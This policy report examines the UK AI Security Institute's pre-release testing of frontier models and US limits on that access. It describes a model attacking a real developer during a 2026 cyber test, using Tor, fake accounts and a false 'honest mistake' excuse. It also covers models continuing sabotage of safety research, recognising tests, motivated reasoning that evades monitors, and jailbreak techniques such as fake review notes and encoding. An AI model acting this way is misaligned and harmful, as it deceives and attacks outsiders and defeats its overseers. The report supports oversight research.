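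During the work with OpenAI, the institute reported weaknesses, the company made changes, and the institute tested again. OpenAI says its engineers changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or trained its filters further. It also built special configurations so that testers could follow up on their findings. This back-and-forth is probably the most useful part of early access, because a company can fix a filter more easily before launch than after criminals have found the weakness.

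The findings also go to national security partners and the institute's foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In a review of its first year, the institute said it could not make all its results public because they often contain sensitive material. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. However, outsiders cannot tell whether withholding a particular result protects the public or spares a company embarrassment.

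Published findings appear in two places. The company may include them in its system card, which it edits. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with separate sections for the institute's work on cyber ability, the strength of safeguards, the model's conduct, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The institute also publishes on its own website, but irregularly. In November 2024 it posted a report on pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and in December 2024 it posted one on an OpenAI model. Its blog lists no further report on a named unreleased model until November 2025, although by then it had spent months testing safeguards for both companies.

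### Which version, and who decides

Companies keep changing a model until launch, and often after it, so the institute may test an early version, or "snapshot", that differs from the one customers get. For one comparison, Souly and colleagues could no longer use the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and had to substitute the released model. They expected the difference to be small because the two had given very similar results on related measures.

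Anthropic's own staff face the same difficulty. They ran some of the biological tests of Mythos 5 on an earlier helpful-only version and did not directly compare its performance with the final model's, though they expected the relevant abilities to be similar. Safeguards can change even faster. Two days after the system card came out, Anthropic revised it to record that one group of Fable 5's safeguards now behaved differently.

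Starting earlier gives testers more time but a less finished model. The institute has considered doing most of its work on an early "proxy" that is close enough to the final version, but in 2024 it regarded how close the proxy must be as an unsolved question. It primarily evaluates general-purpose models, so its tests usually do not cover a government's own chatbot.

The company decides how the test results affect the launch. Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its risk assessment and launch decisions, but it ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5 itself, and one of its own officers has the final say on how a model changes the company's risk analysis. In 2024 the institute began to work on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger particular precautions. It planned to settle in advance which test results would count as crossing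 each threshold. If the company had also accepted a threshold, it would find a bad result harder to dismiss, but the institute would still have no power to stop a release. If testers report a serious weakness two days before a launch, they can only advise the company to wait.

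## What has the UK institute's access produced?

The UK institute's access has led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair weaknesses in their safeguards, often before a model went on sale. It has also let the institute publish measurements of new models that do not rely on the developer's own claims. In July 2026 one of the institute's tests led to an attack on a real software developer, which the institute investigated in detail. There is much less public evidence that any of this changed a release or a government purchase.

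### Repairs to safeguards

In 2025 the institute spent months attacking the protections around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies described the results in general terms that September, presumably because a precise account would help attackers.

According to Anthropic, British and American government testers got past an early version of its filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from the filters by encoding them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because patching that one method would have left similar ones open. OpenAI also made repairs, though they were more routine than Anthropic's.

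The institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, suggests that safeguards were getting stronger. Its testers had needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, an improvement the institute estimated at 40-fold. The institute's work probably contributed, but the companies were strengthening their filters anyway, and nobody has separated the two effects. But in February 2026 the institute published boundary point jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

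Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report for 2025 to 2026, write that tests before release found "dozens" of vulnerabilities in total. This agrees with what the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026. The count is a rough guide to the value of the work, since a filter that misses one odd phrasing and a flaw that opens the whole system could each count as one vulnerability.

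### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The institute's post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

The second test, called "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The success rate could easily shift with more than ten attempts. The average number of steps is better evidence of progress because it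 includes the failed attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's attack simulations. In May the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded that trend. In July the institute and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed American models.

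A government can use results like these to decide how urgently to prepare for attacks. On 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do work that had "previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in software. The warning closely fits the institute's results.

### Would the models sabotage safety research?

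The institute also tested Mythos Preview and other Claude models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, as it had done with earlier models in 2025. It found no case in which a model sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas refusals had been frequent in earlier rounds.

The testers then gave each model work in which sabotage was already under way, to see whether the model would continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. That rate is low, but a company that uses a model for thousands of research tasks cannot ignore it. The situation is artificial, though, because somebody or something else has to start the sabotage. The institute described its methods as still in development.

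### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, between 25 and 28 July 2026, a newer model behaved much worse in circumstances the institute had not planned. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) followed on 4 August, and the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October.

To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, the institute ran seven models on them 122 times in total. Each model had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models open internet access so they could download the tools a human attacker would have.

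In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst of these attacks. Mythos 5 first tried methods that the rules allowed, but they failed. It then concluded that the target system downloaded software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a project to attack. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Attacking a target through software it relies on is called a supply-chain attack.

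Mythos 5 used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's checks on new accounts. It submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the developer to urge them to approve it. A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then used fake accounts to make the change look safe. When a reviewer objected, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. The developer never approved the change.

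In other runs, Mythos 5 set up a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a developer's account. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute says some actions had limited real-world effects, but it found no resulting harm.

The institute's security staff noticed the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. By then some of the activity was up to three days old. Staff found the traffic through general network monitoring because the institute had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran.

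### The institute's own mistakes

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had considered open internet access a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people or attacking outsiders, because it assumed their training made such an instruction unnecessary.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. In certain runs, the instructions barred the model from the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this fault. An impossible task may well push a model to break rules, but this explains only part of the incident, because in some runs the model went beyond its task even though it had what it needed to solve it properly.

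In July the institute described a similar case from an earlier cyber test, which had also been made impossible to solve by mistake. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it showed that a model with internet access and an impossible task might look for a way around the test.

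After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its testing. For about two months, it therefore had less capacity to run the most dangerous tests.

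In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that on 30 July it had disclosed three other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluation environment was misconfigured. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic acknowledged that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the UK incident. The company paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

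### Why did Mythos 5 attack?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The investigators used a feature of long AI tasks called compaction. When the record of a task grows too long for the model, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The investigators took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the developer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet so that nothing it did could reach anyone. In separate runs from the same summaries, they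 asked it about the developer and the limits of its task instead of letting it continue.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the investigators let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

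The investigators also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the developer as simulated. One reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 inferred that an AI agent ran the project. But a human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file. The investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue.

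Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They argue that it is more than a lack of ability, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors. They think the most likely cause is training that rewards finishing the task, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their evidence also comes largely from the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Given the same edited summary, the model often answered that the attack would do harm when asked, but attacked when left to continue. This mismatch is firmer evidence, because it rests partly on what the model did.

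Companies often use a second AI model to read an agent's reasoning and flag misconduct. This monitor may miss the misconduct if the reasoning contains a plausible excuse for it. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason in one of the company's separate incidents.

### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, to put the model under some pressure to find another route. They measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. In runs where it did not try, they examined its reasoning and categorized the main reasons it held back.

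| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
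| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes some of the low scores less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same disposition might have tried. In the replay of the original incident, where the attack was already well advanced, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 both frequently continued it. A model can therefore score close to zero in one test and do badly in another that starts later in the attack.

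GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to interpret. On 28 September the institute reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of runs its reasoning also correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks went beyond its assigned task, whether or not they were simulated. They left Astra out of their replay of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for reliable results.

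According to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Narayan said on 12 October that Google had given the institute access to Gemini 4 Argon, which was then unreleased because of safety concerns. By late November the institute's list of publications had no evaluation of the model. The testers may have sent their findings to Google privately, but outsiders cannot yet compare Argon with the Claude and GPT models on the institute's tests.

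### Why did newer models behave better?

Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that later Claude models attacked less, but they disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. The institute cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

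Anthropic has some evidence of improvement from its own simulations. eWeek reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The 30% is still far higher than the institute's 0.3%, but the two figures measure different things in different scenarios, so neither is the model's "true" rate of misconduct.

The institute's doubt comes from the models' reasoning. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 mention that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended). The newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly answered that it was an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer models did so more often. Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not attack in the replay, and Järviniemi and colleagues thought its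 awareness of a possible test might partly explain this.

Both explanations could be true, since training may have made the newer models more cautious and also better at spotting tests. To separate the two effects, the institute would need scenarios that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, and these are becoming harder to build. Until someone separates them, the institute's position is the safer one for a government, because it does not depend on good conduct in a test carrying over to real use.

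### What awareness does to a test

If a model suspects that it is being tested, passing an alignment evaluation is weak evidence that it is aligned, because the result may show only how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models should be better at hiding such suspicions, so testers cannot rely on finding them in the model's written reasoning.

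Bad results remain more informative than good ones when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said this about a real person. Tests of ability are less affected than tests of conduct, since a model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, whether or not it recognises the exercise. But a model that does recognise it might do badly on purpose, which makes a low score on an ability test less reassuring.

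*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch a model's misconduct. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Early access allowed the institute to follow this trend through successive models from different stages of development, which it could not have done with a single test.

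### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The government published the four-page letter the next day, and Burnham used it in evidence to a committee of MPs.

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main points. The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to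 oversee and control them.

The first of these points fits well with the institute's 2026 test results, which include examples of safeguards failing, models going beyond their instructions and models recognising that they are being evaluated. The forecast about self-improvement needs further evidence about how AI companies do their research and how quickly that research is speeding up, so the directors were right to mark it as uncertain.

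Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its principles would include human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development. His statement published the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The letter is the clearest example of the institute's work reaching the top of government, though it supported an argument for international rules rather than a decision about a particular model.

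### Effects on releases

No company or minister appears to have said publicly that a UK finding delayed or stopped the release of a model. The closest cases are those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which repaired safeguards because of what the testers found, sometimes before launch. Such repairs may delay a launch by a few days, but neither company has said that this happened.

The institute had access to Gemini 4 Argon while Google was holding it back over safety concerns, but Japan Today does not connect the delay with anything the institute found. In the same speech, Narayan urged AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, which a minister with the power to hold back a release would not have needed to do.

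The most serious finding came too late to affect a launch. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the attack on the developer took place in late July. The institute had tested the model before its release but admitted that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. However, the model in the incident ran without its cyber filters, a configuration that was not on general sale, so the finding might not have justified holding back the version that customers received.

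The incident restricted testing. The institute stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations for two months, and Anthropic paused some of its external evaluations. In September, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, although the dispute over that model also involved the American government.

### Effects on what the government buys

There is even less sign that the institute's findings have guided a British decision to buy or deploy a model. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic did not make purchases depend on test results. No department has publicly cited an institute evaluation as a reason for choosing or rejecting a model, including the Anthropic model used in the GOV.UK assistant.

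Some of the institute's work could inform such decisions. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, carried out with the government's Future of Work Unit, on how much AI models raise productivity in common workplace tasks. A department could use the study to judge whether a tool is worth buying, though it covers productivity rather than safety. By October the government had also set up pilot schemes that use frontier AI to find and fix weaknesses in public services. The institute's cyber results would be an obvious guide to choosing models for this work, but the government has not said that it used them for this.

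Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set the requirements for testing AI in sensitive public uses, such as critical infrastructure, and that certified British firms do the testing. They do not want the institute to lead the public sector's adoption of AI, because that would overstretch its technical staff. Under their proposal, a department planning to let an AI agent act on the internet could require a test for the kind of behaviour the institute saw in July, without the institute having to examine every product itself.

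## Can the United States decide what a foreign institute may test?

In practice, the United States can decide this if the model comes from an American company and is not yet on sale. In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off all foreigners, including the UK institute's testers, from Anthropic's two most advanced models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, and in October it dropped the request. The institute's access was voluntary, so Britain had no legal way to insist on it.

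### June: an executive order and an export ban

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star. Its findings came out six days later. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from this work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

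On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the US government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the government would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their cyber abilities. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

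The order does not mention foreign safety institutes. But if the government treats an institute as a trusted partner, the institute has to wait its turn and cannot know in advance which models this will affect. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview".

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defence partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users'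 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an American official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected.

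The UK institute had been looking for the same kind of weakness, as one of several bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. On 9 June Xander Davies, the head of its red team, wrote that the testers had built a working jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Davies's posts and notes that it was unclear whether they had contributed to the ban. Anthropic's account mentions only the Amazon report.

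Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that while the ban lasted, the UK institute could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the ban covered all foreign governments, including close allies that were already using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

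On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CAISI had tested the safeguards with and without the filter. In the same announcement Anthropic promised the US government, but no foreign institute, wider early access to future models, staff to work alongside government evaluators and computing power for their tests.

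The UK institute regained access to Mythos 5, and by 25 July it was running the model in the cyber tests that ended in the attack on a real developer.

### Summer: informal control over releases

Even before the ban ended, the government had begun asking for restrictions rather than ordering them. It asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later made the September request about the UK institute. OpenAI complied and started with a limited release.

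In July CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the lists of organisations that could use the companies' restricted cyber models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. On 4 August officials met technology companies to settle the review process. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the process would apply only to closed models, and it was unclear whether the government would ever publish the details.

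The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the result as de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The description fits what happened in June, when Anthropic lost the right to supply its model even though it had shown the model to the government before release.

### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that Anthropic offered the model through vetting schemes for cyber-defence and life-science specialists. American testers received the model before release, but the UK institute did not.

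OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week, and the UK institute had tested it before its release. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so the danger of sharing a powerful hacking tool does not by itself explain why the institute received Astra but not the other model.

Anthropic gave no public reason. The US government may have pressured the company, which had linked foreign access to its talks with the government. Anthropic might well also have been reluctant to hand over the next version because the institute had lost control of Mythos 5 in July, five weeks earlier, and had paused its riskiest cyber tests.

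British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, ITPro reported on 9 September, citing the Financial Times. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes concern in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The Cabinet Office said publicly that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and cited the Astra test as evidence that its work continued.

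On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that the White House had treated each new frontier model the same way. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

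This makes pressure from Washington the more likely explanation for Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. But the official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the British receiving Astra, unless American testers had already finished with it.

On 22 September, Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to these launches. The models were already public when the story was published, so the institute could have tested them as an ordinary customer, but without access to helpful-only versions.

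### October: the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give the institute their models before release. Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed this in a speech in London the next day. According to Japan Today, Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models.

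"Retain" overstates what the institute had, since it had already missed at least one model. The terms the two governments agreed on are also unclear. The Straits Times reports that developers may share models with the institute before release, but not whether American officials still test them first or whether anyone put the new position in writing.

The reversal came as the administration was becoming more open to safety rules in general. On 9 October its AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing to argue for international regulation.

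### Has the access held?

It has held for at least one major American model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR, an American evaluator, also reported on that model's capabilities.

The September episode delayed the institute's testing of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 but did not prevent it. The institute's analysis of 23 October, published alongside Anthropic's, covered both models, so the institute had obtained Mythos 5.1 within about seven weeks of its launch.

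| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Did the UK institute have it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Yes, but the export ban cut off access on 12 June |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not |
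| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Unreleased when the institute received it | Yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Mid-November | Unclear |

For GPT-6.2 there is only the Foreign Office minister's general assurance of 3 December. According to Parallel Parliament, the government's policy is not to comment on which models the institute is testing, so OpenAI may have shared GPT-6.2 without either side announcing it. The same policy would make it harder for outsiders to notice if access stopped again. They learned of the earlier stoppage from journalists in September.

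### How a home government can stop a test

The US government has two main ways to stop a foreign institute from testing an American model. It can ask the company not to share the model, or use export law to forbid the company from sharing it.

A request from Washington works because the institute's access depends on the company's consent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would break its British memorandum by refusing the institute. Refusing Washington is much riskier. A company may want government contracts and a place among the government's trusted partners, and since June it has known that the Commerce Department can take its newest product off the market within hours. RUSI writes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded."

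The export route relies on the Commerce Department's power to control which technology goes to foreigners. HSF Kramer describes the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which tell one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The department can send such a letter without first writing a general rule, and can withdraw it just as quickly. In June, the department used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models for the first time.

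The legal basis for the controls is open to dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government because its Canadian teams lost access. Anthropic negotiated instead and had the controls lifted in 18 days. This was probably faster than a lawsuit, but Anthropic never tested the government's authority in court.

A request is easier to repeat than a ban. The June ban took Fable 5 away from both American and foreign customers, and more than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter against it. The September request affected only a foreign testing body. It cost the companies no sales, and the public might never have heard of it if someone had not told Politico.

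Neither method requires U.S. officials to deal with the host government, because they can go directly to the company. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments accepted that a company's home government would take the lead in having the company's models tested, but they did not settle whether it could also prevent other governments from testing them.

### Test first or test together?

The American case for getting access first is about security. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone whose systems have not been repaired, and each additional organisation that receives it early increases the risk of a leak. The United States also has a practical reason to want early access, because its agencies and companies run many of the systems an attacker could target.

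This is a good argument for limiting who may use a new model, but a weaker one for excluding a testing body. The UK institute would test the model for dangers under confidentiality and report its findings to the developer. American officials could reply that the institute's own test environment failed in July and let a model attack outsiders. That is a serious objection, although the official Politico quoted did not raise it, and the institute had tightened its controls by 1 October.

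British officials have defended joint work mainly in general terms. In September the Cabinet Office said of AI risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Chatham House argued more specifically in July that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in a crisis caused by AI, and does not prepare the United States for one.

The tests of Fable 5 support the case for testing in parallel. American officials, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards. The UK team still built a jailbreak within hours of getting access, and Amazon's researchers found another way to bypass the safeguards. Neither was a universal jailbreak, but they suggest that different teams find different weaknesses. If the teams work at the same time, a company can fix more of those weaknesses before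 launch.

If American officials use their full 30 days before the British start, the developer must either postpone its launch or leave the institute very little time. The institute estimates that a full set of tests can take more than a month. A developer under commercial pressure will probably not wait that long, so a rule that the US goes first could mean that the UK tests after release. Testing at the same time avoids this, and the US government could still ask the institute to withhold its findings until American systems are safe.

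### Countries with less influence in Washington

The UK recovered its access within three weeks of the request becoming public, but it had unusual advantages. Bloomberg describes its institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that the UK was the leader in testing AI models. The two governments' institutes also test models together, so the Americans had something to lose. Most host countries could not offer the United States as much, and a company that refused their institutes access might face little more than a complaint.

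Countries without their own test teams would also suffer if the UK institute received models only after release, because they would have to rely for longer on what the developer and the US government choose to publish. In April, other governments could read the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week.

A sovereign partnership doesn't offer much protection either. The June directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. If the Commerce Department used the same wording again, a new directive would presumably cover a ministry whose chatbot runs in a data centre in its own capital, as well as the institute that wanted to test it. The host country could then lose the service and the ability to test it at the same time. The June ban left Anthropic's older models available, so a ministry that had prepared to switch to one could have kept its service running. HSF Kramer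 advises businesses to review their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access, and the advice applies equally to governments.

At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. This could help the countries it admits, but Chatham House warns that it would increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between those countries and the rest. It might also do little for testing, because permission to use a model is different from the access needed to test it.

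An institute that cannot rely on Washington's approval can still test open-weight models, which the American review process does not cover. This does not help an institute whose government already uses a closed American model in its public services. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to push more countries towards open ones, many of them Chinese. The United States wants other countries to build on American AI, so this gives it a commercial reason for restraint.

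## What access do the institutes of Japan and South Korea have?

The Japanese and South Korean institutes have written cooperation agreements with American AI companies, but there is no public sign that either institute has tested an American model before its release. Japan's agreements cover the exchange of evaluation methods. South Korea's agreement with Anthropic goes further by providing for safety evaluations of models and agents. Japan's government and several of its financial institutions also got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June 2026, but for cyber defence rather than testing.

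### Japan's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI

The Japanese institute signed its own memoranda with the companies, as the American institute had done in 2024, but they deal with model testing only in general terms. The first, with Anthropic, dates from 29 October 2025. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's short notice of the signing, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the memorandum is meant to advance the science of AI evaluation. The two sides will share what they know about how companies can assess an AI model's abilities, weaknesses and dangers. They will also exchange views on where the technology is heading and support work on tools and benchmarks that several countries could use.

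Under these terms, companies run the evaluations and the institute learns how they do it. This is useful to a young institute, but it does not let it check whether Anthropic's results are right.

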